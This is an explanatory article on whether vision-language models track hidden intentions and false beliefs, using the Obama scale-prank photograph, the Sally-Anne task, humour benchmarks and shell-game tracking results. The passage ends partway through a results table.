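# Whether multimodal AI models track hidden intentions and false beliefs in images and video

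## A prank in a photograph and what a viewer must infer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video frames as well as text. Such models can describe what a picture shows. People can also infer things the picture doesn't show outright, such as that one person is hiding something from another, or that a character in a film believes something the audience knows to be wrong. These judgements rely on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Researchers are studying whether vision-language models have anything like it. The question also matters in practice because developers use models to monitor AI agents and people, and someone has tried to hide much of the behaviour these models need to catch.

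One photograph illustrates most of the problem. On 9 August 2010, Barack Obama and his staff were passing through a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in Austin when Marvin Nicholson, the White House trip director, stopped to weigh himself. Obama stood behind him and put a toe on the back of the scale. White House photographer Pete Souza took the picture. Souza says in Reading the Pictures' *Anticipating a Conversation with Pete Souza at Photoville* (2017) that Nicholson kept sliding the scale's lever, and that "Everyone but Marvin was in on the joke." Two aides and a Secret Service agent are laughing in the background of the photograph.

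Two years later, Andrej Karpathy used the photograph in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012) to show how far computers were from understanding images. He listed what a person has to work out to find the picture funny. He contrasted this list with the tests of the day, which asked a program to give a whole image one label or to draw boxes around the objects in it. He concluded, "We are very, very far and this depresses me." He doubted that more data and better training tricks would be enough, and suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world before it could understand such a scene.

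### The inferences in the joke

A viewer must first work out the physical situation. The scale takes up a few white pixels against a pale background, and Karpathy argued that viewers find it mostly from Nicholson's pose and from knowing how people use scales. They must also infer that Obama's foot is on the scale, which requires judging depth because the position of his leg in a flat image doesn't settle it. A scale registers any force applied to it, so the pressure from his toe raises the reading.

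The viewer must also infer what Nicholson can know, which depends on his perceptual access, meaning what he was in a position to see or hear. Obama is behind him, outside his field of view, and a light push from a toe is hard to feel. The room has three mirrors, so the viewer must recognise that some of the figures are reflections and judge that no mirror shows Nicholson the foot. Karpathy's list omits this last step, probably because people take it without noticing.

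Obama's step onto the scale is a concealed action, meaning one done so that at least one person in the scene does not notice it. The purpose matters, because if somebody had accidentally left a bag leaning on the scale, the reading would be just as wrong and Nicholson just as unaware, but there would be no prank. To see a prank, the viewer has to attribute an intention to Obama, meaning an outcome he is acting to bring about. Here, the intended outcome is that Nicholson reads a number that is too high and does not know why.

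Nicholson doesn't know about the prank, so he falsely believes that the reading is his own weight. A false belief is one that a character holds but the viewer knows is wrong, usually because the character missed an event. Karpathy also predicted that the number would puzzle Nicholson within seconds and upset him slightly, because people are self-conscious about their weight.

To understand why the laughing men are amused, a viewer must attribute to them a second-order belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes. They find Nicholson's coming confusion funny, so they must think that he thinks he is alone on the scale.

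A viewer has to infer these mental states, and the photograph alone does not quite prove them. The men might be laughing at a remark Obama has just made. Souza's account and the official White House caption settle the question. The caption, which Beale reproduced in *Prankster of The United States*, describes Nicholson as "unaware to the President's action". Anyone who builds a test from candid pictures faces the same difficulty, because the correct answer has to come from someone who was there or from agreement among viewers.

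### False belief and the Sally-Anne task

Developmental psychologists studied this ability in children for decades before anyone tested it in computers. Their standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its best-known version, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. A child who can track Sally's beliefs answers "in the basket". *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review chapter (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), places the development of theory of mind between the ages of four and six.

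The test depends on Sally being absent when Anne moves the marble. If Sally stayed and watched, she would correctly believe that the marble is in the box, and a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by naming the marble's actual location. This problem arises with any true belief, because the belief matches the fact and a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the child used. When Sally misses the move, her belief is false, so a child who names the marble's actual location gets the answer wrong. Ignorance is less useful to the experimenter, because if Sally had never known where the marble was, there would be no particular place where she ought to look.

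Wimmer and Perner also saw a link with deception, which Keller and Eisenmann take up. To deceive someone on purpose, a person has to make the other's false belief part of their plan, which requires understanding that others can have false beliefs. The intention and the false belief in the locker room are therefore hard to separate. A viewer who misses Nicholson's belief can still see a man with his foot on a scale, but can't explain why he put it there.

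A model can answer the Sally-Anne question correctly without tracking what anyone believes, because the rule "name the first place the object was" always gives the right answer. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested language models for this kind of failure by altering familiar text-only tasks so that the false belief disappeared. In one of the original tasks, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, often passed the original task but failed to recognise that the belief had changed in the altered one.

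Researchers disagree about what that failure means. Pi and colleagues (2025), whose work Keller and Eisenmann review, traced many of the errors to a gap in knowledge about the world. The models had not recognized that a person holding a transparent bag sees what is in it. When the researchers stated this in the text, many of the errors went away. On this reading, the models could represent a belief well enough but failed at the earlier step of judging what the person could see. The distinction matters more for pictures than for stories, because a writer can state that Sally left the room, while a viewer of the locker-room photograph has to work out from poses, sight lines and mirrors that Nicholson cannot see the foot before reasoning about what he believes.

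Early models also had trouble with second-order tasks, which ask what one character thinks another believes. Van Duijn and colleagues found in 2023 that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order version of the Sally-Anne task but did not always pass when the researchers reworded it or changed its details. The models they tested are now several generations old.

### How a model takes in a picture or a video

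A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The software converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model adjusts each vector based on the ones before it.

In a typical multimodal model, the software cuts an image into small squares, or patches, and a trained network called a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors that the language model can handle alongside words. The encoder is necessary because raw colour values make poor input. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left may change the numbers in every patch, even though the scene is the same.

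DeepMind's Flamingo, an early and influential vision-language model, is an example of this arrangement (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022). A vision encoder first produces a grid of features for the image. A second component condenses the grid into 64 visual tokens, however large the input. New layers feed these tokens into a language model that DeepMind had already trained on text and whose weights stayed fixed. For video, Flamingo takes one frame per second, encodes each frame separately, adds a signal marking its position in time, and condenses the whole clip, also into 64 tokens.

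Both steps can lose important details. Such a model receives a ten-second clip as about ten stills, so a half-second hand movement may fall between two of them, which is one possible cause of failure in tests with hidden objects. In a still image, compression can lose small details. The toe and the edge of the scale are a tiny part of the locker-room photograph, and if the visual tokens do not carry them, the language model lacks the information it needs to understand the joke.

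Training then ties the pictures to words. Flamingo learns to assign high probability to the text that accompanies images and videos on the web:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{\le \ell})$$

Here $y$ is the text, $y_\ell$ is its $\ell$-th token, and $x_{\le \ell}$ is the set of images or videos that come before that token. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier tokens and the preceding images or videos. The formula has no term for beliefs or intentions. If the model learns to track them, it does so because they help predict what people write alongside images and videos.

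Developers also train many newer models to write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before answering. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves performance on tasks of logic and relational reasoning. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can first write that the man behind has a foot on the scale, then that the man in front is looking the other way, and then infer what the man in front believes. The chain of thought cannot recover a detail that the visual tokens lost unless the system can also return to the picture, for instance by enlarging part of it.

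### Flamingo and the locker-room photograph

In May 2022 Roman Ring, one of Flamingo's developers, answered Karpathy's post by showing the model in a conversation about the scale photograph. The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* reports that Karpathy called the demonstration "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some of the model's answers were wrong or inexact, and the questions steered it heavily. Karpathy could not tell whether Flamingo had got the joke, though he thought it was "clearly on track to" get it.

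The complaint about steering is serious. A questioner who asks whether the man on the scale knows about the foot behind him has already pointed to the foot and suggested that somebody may not know about it. Finding the relevant detail unprompted is perhaps the hardest part of the task, and the questioner has done it for the model. Still, even Karpathy's guarded verdict fits poorly with his 2012 suspicion that a machine might need a body. Flamingo had no body and, according to Alayrac and colleagues, was trained on text and images from about 43 million webpages, some two billion captioned images and 27 million short captioned videos.

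That material raises a further difficulty, which also applies to every later model. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer correctly without making the inference the test is meant to measure, and the caption is the shortcut for this photograph. Within weeks of the event, The Next Web's *President Obama is a prankster* (2010) had explained the prank in one sentence beside the picture. The official caption that Beale reproduced also describes Nicholson's state of mind. Karpathy's post has listed all the inferences in order since 2012. Azerbayev's Yale lecture *Flamingo* (2023) taught the photograph as "Andrej Karpathy's CV Challenge" (CV for computer vision), and Eversberg's *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (2024) went over it again. A model trained on the open web may need only to recognise the picture and repeat what people say about it.

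A fluent explanation of this image from a current model is weak evidence of theory of mind, because the model may already know the caption. But a model that knows the caption could also be capable of the inference, so the explanation doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Mistakes, including Flamingo's in 2022, are more informative than successes because the model made them even though the answer was in wide circulation.

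Text-only research had the same problem with published tests. Keller and Eisenmann recount that Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks, and that critics replied that the tasks were probably in its training data. The same year, Chen and colleagues wrote a set of theory-of-mind tasks from scratch. GPT-4 no longer matched people on these new tasks, but it scored only about ten percentage points lower on all of them.

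### Scores, guessing and paired questions

Testing a model on many new pictures gives a score, which a conversation about one picture does not, but the score means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. Chance is 33% with three options and 50% with two. *Vision language models are blind*, which tested models from 2024 on very simple visual tasks, shows how much the chance level can matter. GPT-4o scored 72.67% at judging whether two circles overlap and 70.18% at naming the circled letter in a word. These scores are similar, but chance is 50% on the first task and only 5.77% on the second. GPT-4o therefore covered about 45% of the distance between chance and a perfect score with the circles, and 68% with the letters. On a task with pentagons it scored 17.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

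Luck also affects scores on small tests. On 30 questions with three options each, guessing gives 33% on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 9 percentage points, so a model could score 45% by guessing.

Ullman's method of altering the scene can expose a shortcut that comparing a score with chance would miss, because a model that uses a shortcut is not guessing. The method also works with pictures. A test could use two staged photographs of a man on a scale, with a colleague's foot on the scale behind him. In one he faces forward, and in the other he is looking down at the foot. The question for each picture is whether he knows why the reading is so high. A model that has merely learned that the victim of a prank never knows will answer "no" both times and get half of the single questions right, the same as random guessing would on average. If the test gives credit only when both answers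 in a pair are right, random guessing will average 25%, while the model's fixed rule will score zero.

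## Jokes, cartoons and pranks as tests

Researchers use humour to test vision-language models because a description of what a funny picture shows usually leaves out why it is funny. In many jokes, the missing part is something a character doesn't know. Examples include the man on the scale and, in slapstick, the walker who doesn't see the banana skin that the audience has seen. To explain a joke like this, a model has to say who is unaware of what, which is close to what a false-belief task requires.

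Many jokes don't depend on anyone's ignorance, and existing benchmarks mix them with jokes that do. A good score for understanding humour is therefore only indirect evidence that a model tracks beliefs.

### Incongruity and resolution

Much of this research draws on incongruity-resolution theory, which holds that a joke presents something that conflicts with what the audience expects, then offers a way of looking at it in which the conflict makes a kind of sense. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) discusses a cartoon in which a giant amoeba occupies an aeroplane seat. The man beside it is gesturing at it and complaining to a woman. The incongruity is that amoebas are microscopic and do not fly as passengers. The caption, "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats," resolves the incongruity by treating the amoeba as an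 ordinary inconsiderate traveller who takes up too much room.

To get this joke, a viewer has to notice that the man is annoyed and know how airlines treat passengers who need extra space. But nobody in the cartoon is mistaken about anything, so a model could explain the joke perfectly without representing a false belief.

*ViMU* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a clip that comes closer to a false-belief test. A cartoon Isaac Newton sits reading under a tree, and a child catches the apple above his head. The joke is that physics suffers a setback because the apple never reaches him. The joke depends on a concealed action, since Newton must not notice the apple. Even so, he is unaware of the apple rather than mistaken about it, and a viewer could get the joke without considering what he thinks is happening, just by seeing that the apple never lands.

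### The New Yorker caption contest

Each week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one, and editors choose three finalists. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turns 14 years of these contests into a benchmark with three tasks. In matching, the model sees five captions and must choose the one written for the cartoon. The other four were finalists in other contests, so they are good jokes, but about other cartoons. In ranking, the model must choose between a finalist and a weaker entry for the same cartoon. In explanation, it must write why the caption is funny, and human judges compare its answer with one written by a member of the research team.

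One cartoon shows people drinking from enormous mugs, with the winning caption "Can you please pass the cow?" The model has to notice that the mugs are too big, then connect a huge coffee with a huge amount of milk. A losing entry, "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", also fits the picture, so the model can't do the ranking task by relevance alone.

Hessel and colleagues tested some models on the images and others on written descriptions of them. Their results, updated in 2023, are now out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The best model working from images was a version of CLIP, which scores how well a picture and a text go together, that they had trained further on the contest. It matched 62.3% of captions correctly, where chance is 20%. GPT-4, working from descriptions and five solved examples, reached 84.5%. People looking at the cartoons reached 94%.

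CLIP and GPT-4 differ in much more than their input, so a fairer comparison keeps the language model the same. T5-11B, an older Google model, scored 70.8% with human descriptions and 51.8% with descriptions that another model generated from the image. The human descriptions included a statement of what was unusual in the scene, so the 19-point gap reflects both errors in recognizing the objects and failures to notice which of them is odd.

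A T5-11B model trained only on the captions scored 19.4% on matching, about what guessing would give, so the wording of the options did not reveal the answer. In the ranking task, it predicted the editors' choices 64.5% of the time without seeing the cartoons, and people who had seen them scored 64.6%. Predicting what editors like is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the picture. People were far better than the model at predicting the crowd's votes (83.7% against 59.4%).

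Judges preferred human explanations to GPT-4's in about two-thirds of pairs. GPT-4 usually lost badly when it misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is about disliking modern architecture. GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture, but the joke is about the cave.

### Training a model on how jokes work

Vural and colleagues asked whether a model would do better if its training spelled out the incongruity and the resolution. They used versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open-weight vision-language models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each version first on guides to caption writing, discussions among caption writers and general text, and then on worked analyses like the one of the amoeba. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, wrote these analyses from human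 descriptions of the cartoons, following a fixed template. GPT-4o then reworded them to sound like comments on an image.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model answered the same question several times, and the training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

$$R = \lambda_a R_a + \lambda_f R_f + \mathbb{I}[R_a = 1]\,(\lambda_p R_p + \lambda_s R_s)$$

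Here $R_a$ rewards choosing the right caption, $R_f$ using the required format, $R_p$ reasoning that mentions what is actually in the cartoon, and $R_s$ writing like a good caption writer. The $\lambda$ terms are weights. The indicator $\mathbb{I}[R_a = 1]$ equals one when the chosen caption is correct and zero otherwise, so vivid reasoning that led to a wrong answer added no reward. A small language model scored $R_p$ and $R_s$, checking the reasoning against up to ten descriptions of each cartoon.

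The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the model had to tell one of the crowd's ten favourite captions from one the crowd ranked around 1,000th.

| | Matching (chance 20) | Ranking (chance 50) | Top 10 or 1,000th (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before training | 42.7 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| 7B, after training | 59.7 | 64.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, before training | 46.7 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
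| 32B, after training | 62.7 | 68.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, before training | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 |
| 72B, after training | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| Non-expert people | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| Expert caption writer | 100 | 100 | 60.0 |

The training helped at every size, and the largest version beat both o3 and the non-experts at ranking. Vural and colleagues describe this as approaching expert level, which overstates the result, since their expert scored 100%. The expert did much worse at predicting the crowd's taste, scoring 60% in the last column and 40% on a closer comparison between captions placed around 30th and 300th. These ranking tasks measure agreement with an audience as much as they measure understanding.

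On matching, the 21 non-experts in the 2026 study got 53% right, whereas people in the study by Hessel and colleagues got 94%. The earlier figure came from three people, two of whom had helped create the benchmark, while the third knew the project. Vural and colleagues think that understanding this kind of humour takes long familiarity with it, which may account for much of the gap. o3 scores about 30 points above the non-experts and 11 below the earlier group, so whether a model has reached human level on this benchmark depends on which people it is compared with.

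It is also unclear how much the model learned about jokes as such. Vural and colleagues call the worked analyses the main source of improvement, but when they trained the 7B model on those alone, matching rose only from 42.7% to 47.0%. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step raised it to 46.3%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 56.7%. When they kept the first two stages but rewarded only correct answers and correct format, matching reached 60.7%, slightly above the full method, although ranking was 6 points lower. Most of the gain in matching seems to have come from practice with feedback on the answer, and a model can improve this way without reasoning as the template lays out.

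### Detecting a joke and locating it

Researchers can use comics to break the task into smaller parts. *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PixelHumor, a benchmark of 2,800 online comics from seven sources, including *Peanuts*, *Garfield* and *XKCD*. The paper tests six models, of which the strongest are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024.

All six were nearly perfect at saying whether a comic was humorous. Their F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases found), were between 0.982 and 0.984. Ryan and colleagues point out that only 33 of the comics were labelled as not humorous, and a short calculation shows how much that matters. A program that answers "yes" every time has a precision of 2,767/2,800, or 0.988, and a recall of 1. For the humorous comics this gives

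$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.988 \times 1}{0.988 + 1} \approx 0.994$$

The program scores zero on the rest. Ryan and colleagues weighted each class by its size, so the program's overall score would be about 0.988 × 0.994, or 0.982. The two smallest models got the same score, and the best models did only 0.002 better, so the near-perfect scores are almost no evidence of detection ability.

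The other tasks were harder to pass with a default answer. GPT-4o had the best F1 at picking the panel that contributes most to the joke (0.765) and at deciding whether the humour comes from the words, the drawing or both (0.626). Ryan and colleagues also gave the panels random number labels and had the models list these in reading order. Gemini got 64.5% of comics right and GPT-4o 61.4%. They treat the errors as a failure to follow the narrative, but a person could do the task by reading from left to right without following the story. In many wrong answers, the models counted up from one instead of listing the random labels, which looks more like an error in using the labels than a misunderstanding of the plot.

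The explanations are most relevant to theory of mind. People rated GPT-4o's explanations of 350 comics at 5.8 out of 7 on average. In a separate study of 70 comics, judges picked the best of seven explanations, one by a person and six by models. They chose the human one 48 times and GPT-4o's 14 times. The models often appealed to absurdity or surprise in general terms and missed the specific point of the joke. Judges can rate such an explanation well when they read it alone, and notice how vague it is only when they compare it with a better one. GPT-4o also made plain errors. For example, it said Santa Claus was hijacking a rocket that was actually about to hit him.

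### Silent comedy and short videos

Comics and captioned cartoons contain text, so models may rely largely on the words to understand them. To reduce this reliance, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built *v-Hub* from 1,218 short clips that are funny without speech. Of these, 267 come from Charlie Chaplin's silent films and the rest from social media and YouTube, including some from an earlier collection, *FunQA* (2023).

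Each model had to choose the caption that matched a clip from five options and explain the humour. Shi and colleagues gave it a detailed written description of the clip, the video without sound, or the video with its music and sound effects. The table shows the four models with reported results for all three conditions. The explanation score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the events in the model's explanation match those in a human's.

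| | Matching: description | Matching: silent video | Matching: video and sound | Explanation: description | Explanation: silent video | Explanation: video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.342 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 65.6% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 0.316 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| MiniCPM2.6-o (8B) | 53.1% | 36.2% | 44.2% | 0.325 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
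| video-SALMONN-2 (7B) | 35.9% | 24.3% | 24.0% | 0.317 | 0.052 | 0.066 |

When silent video replaced the description, Gemini's matching score fell by only 3.5 points, but its explanation score halved. The wrong captions come from other clips, so a model can often match a caption about a cake to the video with a cake in it without understanding the joke. It can't explain the joke that way. Adding sound considerably improved matching for two of the models but barely improved explanations.

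Like the descriptions of the New Yorker cartoons, these descriptions contain more than what a camera would record. Shi and colleagues told their annotators to avoid inferences but to include every detail needed to understand the humour, so the annotators had to get the joke to know which details to include. A model that does well with the description and badly with the video may have detected the crucial object in the video without identifying it as important.

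Gemini also did better on clips with on-screen text. Among clips where sound added nothing to the humour, it matched 71.5% of those with written words in the picture and 56.9% of those without. These are different clips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, but it fits the general pattern. The balance was more even in an older study, *Can Language Models Laugh at YouTube Short-form Videos?* (Ko, Lee and Kim, 2023), which converted clips into text for GPT-3.5. For clips that included speech, leaving out the visual information hurt GPT-3.5's explanations about as much as leaving out the speech.

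### Newer models and broader tests

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed tests of humour in still images and ran newer models on several of them in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*. The best model scored below people on every test of interpretation that had a human score. On two-panel comics with a contradiction between the panels, Qwen3.5-27B chose the right moral 84.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for people. When filling in missing meanings in memes, the best model scored 60.4% and people scored 81.9%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the well-known models in the comparison, still had the highest score for matching captions to New Yorker cartoons, at 82.3%.

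Longer reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Liang and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of which writes out an extended chain of thought. The reasoning version was better at recognising dark humour (66.4% against 49.4%), but worse at matching New Yorker captions (46.5% against 50.9%) and at predicting the next panel of a manga (32.8% against 48.6%). The researchers suggest that extra reasoning can help the model find an implied intention in some cases but distract it from what the picture plainly shows in others.

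Li and Wang's ViMU benchmark, from which the Newton clip comes, covers irony, mockery and other implied meanings in 588 online videos. Its questions avoid the kind of hints that steered Flamingo. In the free-form task, the model only has to say what the whole video means. None of the 16 models averaged above 50% across four tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 73% for its free-form interpretations, but only 17% and 21% when it had to select all the rhetorical devices and social attitudes that applied. Either the model interpreted the videos well without grasping how they worked, or the categories are so debatable that a competent viewer could also choose the wrong set. The free-form score is probably the better measure of whether the model understood what the videos meant.

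### Pranks

Practical jokes would be a better test than any of this material, because they usually involve a concealed action and an unaware victim. But researchers do not seem to have published a benchmark built on practical jokes or hidden-camera pranks. The closest examples are in datasets made for other purposes.

A prank appears in *Valley* (2023), which describes an early video assistant. A woman returns from holiday to find that her sister has covered the inside of her house in aluminium foil. From the video's title and caption, which both call it a prank, ChatGPT wrote a question about how the prank might affect the sisters' relationship. A model could answer this sensibly without the video, and the question isn't about what the woman believed as she opened the door.

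Shi and colleagues include a clip that is at least close to a practical joke. A man puts a battery on a supermarket conveyor belt, and it rolls backwards as fast as the belt moves forwards, so the cashier keeps waiting for it to arrive. In explaining the humour, they mention the physics of a rolling cylinder but not whether the man did it on purpose or what the cashier thought was happening. A model could therefore give a similar explanation without mentioning what either person intended or believed. Their safety rules excluded videos with bullying or jump scares, which probably removed many clearer pranks.

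### From explaining a joke to tracking a belief

A model could explain the scale photograph by repeating what people have written about it, without tracking Nicholson's false belief. Models could use the same shortcut, and several others, on the humour benchmarks.

*The New Yorker* publishes its finalist captions beside the cartoons, so a model could match them from memory, by recalling either the right caption or the cartoons that the four wrong ones belong to. Vural and colleagues kept the test cartoons out of their own training material but could not do the same for o3. They note that OpenAI has a partnership with the magazine's publisher, though this does not show that o3 trained on the captions. There is some evidence against the memory explanation in v-HUB, where models generally did worse on Chaplin's films, which are among the most widely discussed comedies ever made, than on recent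 clips (49% against 57% on matching for Qwen2.5-Omni, without sound). Memory of written commentary can't have helped much with the Chaplin films, perhaps because few people have described each gag in words.

The material around a joke can also reveal its point, as the title of the foil video does. Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer more subtly. In v-HUB's matching task, the correct answer is an imaginative caption, while the four wrong ones are plain descriptions of other clips. A model could in principle pick the correct caption by its style, without watching the video. Hessel and colleagues ruled out this problem for their matching task by training a model on captions alone, and the same check would be easy to run on any other benchmark.

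Grading is also a problem, because automatic measures that compare an explanation with a reference text can reward the wrong thing. On one measure of shared wording, GPT-3 scored slightly above GPT-4, although human judges preferred GPT-4's explanations 93% of the time. Human judges may also be swayed by writing style. Hessel and colleagues examined the eight cases in which all the judges preferred GPT-4's explanation to the human writer's. In five of them, the two explanations expressed the same idea, and GPT-4's was at most more formal, detailed or fluent. A judge who likes how an explanation is written may not notice that it never says what the victim believed.

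New recordings without words would rule out some of these explanations. A model can't have memorised the caption of an unpublished clip, and without a title, speech or on-screen text, no words can reveal that the clip shows a prank. v-HUB partly meets these conditions, since 722 of its clips are funny through the visuals alone, but all of its material was already public. A neutral question like the ones Li and Wang use would avoid hinting at the joke.

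Even so, a new prank video usually ends with the victim's shock and somebody else's laughter. From those reactions, a model can infer that the victim wasn't expecting the prank without ever representing what she did expect. Stopping the clip early avoids this. In the foil example, the video would end with the woman's hand on the front door, and the question would be what she thinks she is about to see. The right answer is her house as she left it, and no facial expression at that point reveals this.

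## Following hidden objects and concealed actions in video

Before a model can work out what the victim of a prank believes, it has to detect what the prankster did. Suppose someone switches two boxes while a character's back is turned. A model that misses the switch will treat the character's belief as true, however well it reasons about minds. Researchers can test this step separately, with videos in which an object is hidden and nobody's beliefs matter. They call the skill state tracking, which means updating a hidden fact, such as which cup holds the ball, after each event.

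### The shell game by hand

In the shell game, a performer hides a ball under one of three identical cups and then swaps the cups in pairs. Say the ball starts on the left, and the performer swaps left and middle, then middle and right, then left and middle again. The first swap moves the ball to the middle, the second moves it to the right, and the third leaves it there. A viewer who misses the second swap will think the third moves the ball from the middle to the left. This viewer reasoned correctly about every swap they saw and can't detect the mistake from the last frame.

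Errors like this compound. If a viewer sees each swap correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing all five swaps correctly in a short game is $0.9^5$, or 59%. For 16 swaps, it is $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%.

The final answer will be right more often than that, because a missed swap may not involve the ball and a second error can cancel the first. Suppose that each swap involves a random pair of the three cups, and that a viewer who misses one leaves the ball where they thought it was. A missed swap then spoils a correct belief two times in three and happens to repair a wrong one a third of the time. If the viewer sees each swap with probability $q$, the chance of a right answer after $n$ swaps is

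$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,q^{\,n}$$

With $q = 0.9$ this gives 73% after five swaps and 46% after 16. In longer games it approaches the chance level of 33%.

### Identical cups

Researchers tested models on filmed cup games for some years before anyone checked how much tracking the games required. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) examined the 189 cup-game clips in the Perception Test, a 2023 video benchmark. In some clips, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the right one from a single frame. In others, nobody shuffled the cups. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the end of 2025, scored 80% on the full set. On the 65 clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, slightly below chance.

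Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench, published in March 2026, from computer-generated videos with no such cues. It has 50 cup games and 50 card games in which the viewer must follow a queen after the dealer turns it face down. Each video shows three objects and five swaps and lasts about 12 seconds. Each swap takes two seconds, so even a model that receives one frame per second, as Flamingo did, gets at least two frames of it, enough in principle to tell which objects changed places.

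Every existing model tested scored near 33%. Most located the ball almost perfectly when there were no swaps, but accuracy fell sharply after a single swap and soon reached chance. Using only two cups didn't help, although the answer then depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning listed the swaps in order, with times, and updated the ball's position sensibly after each one, but the swaps often didn't match those in the video. In clips without any swaps, the model often described a long series of swaps that hadn't happened when asked where the ball ended up. It answered almost perfectly when asked where the ball started. It may have been describing how shell games usually go.

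### Composing permutations

Liu and Lee also gave a theoretical reason to expect trouble. A swap is a permutation, meaning a rearrangement of the objects, and the final arrangement is the composition of all the permutations in order:

$$\pi = \pi_{T-1} \circ \cdots \circ \pi_1 \circ \pi_0$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the rearrangement between frame $t$ and the next frame. The order of the rearrangements matters. Swapping left and middle, then middle and right, moves a ball from the left to the right, but the same swaps in reverse order move it to the middle. A model therefore can't get the answer just by counting how often each kind of swap occurs.

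A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work had shown that such a network, if it answers immediately, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are solvable by circuits of constant depth. Liu and Lee proved that tracking five or more identical objects is complete for a class called NC¹, meaning that it is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. In NC¹, the depth of the circuits may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Their proof takes a problem already known to be complete, finding the combined result of a long series of swaps of five items, and turns it into a video that shows each swap. Any program that could track the objects in the video could therefore solve the original problem.

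Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can answer directly for videos of every length with five or more identical objects. A chain of thought avoids this limit. Once a model has written "the ball is now in the middle", it only has to apply the next swap to that position, and it can repeat this step until the video ends.

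However, the theorem doesn't explain the scores on VET-Bench. It covers five or more objects, and there may be shortcuts for fewer. It also concerns videos of unlimited length. With three cups there are three possible swaps, so a five-swap game has only $3^5 = 243$ possible sequences, and a network could in principle store the answer to each.

Liu and Lee trained a small Qwen model on 500 cup games using only the final answer to each, and after 60 passes through the set it still did no better than guessing. They had more success with Molmo2, an open-weight model that can already output the coordinates of an object it follows. They trained it to write the coordinates at half-second intervals before answering, using 300 text examples with invented paths and no video. The training took three minutes and raised its accuracy on VET-Bench from near chance to 91%.

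### Results later in 2026

The finding that no existing model could play the shell game held for only a few months. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October, and *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested others in November. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance at 33. In a direct answer, the model writes no chain of thought. The last column covers 107 Perception Test clips left after Liu and Lee removed those with visual shortcuts.

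| | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Filmed cup games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 34 | 40 | – | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94 | 96 | – | 68.2 |
| GPT-6.1, with reasoning | 100 | 100 | – | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 38 | 42 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 100 | 34 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | 32 | – |
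| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 92 | 78 | – |
| Molmo2, writing coordinates | 92 | 90 | 70 | 32.7 |

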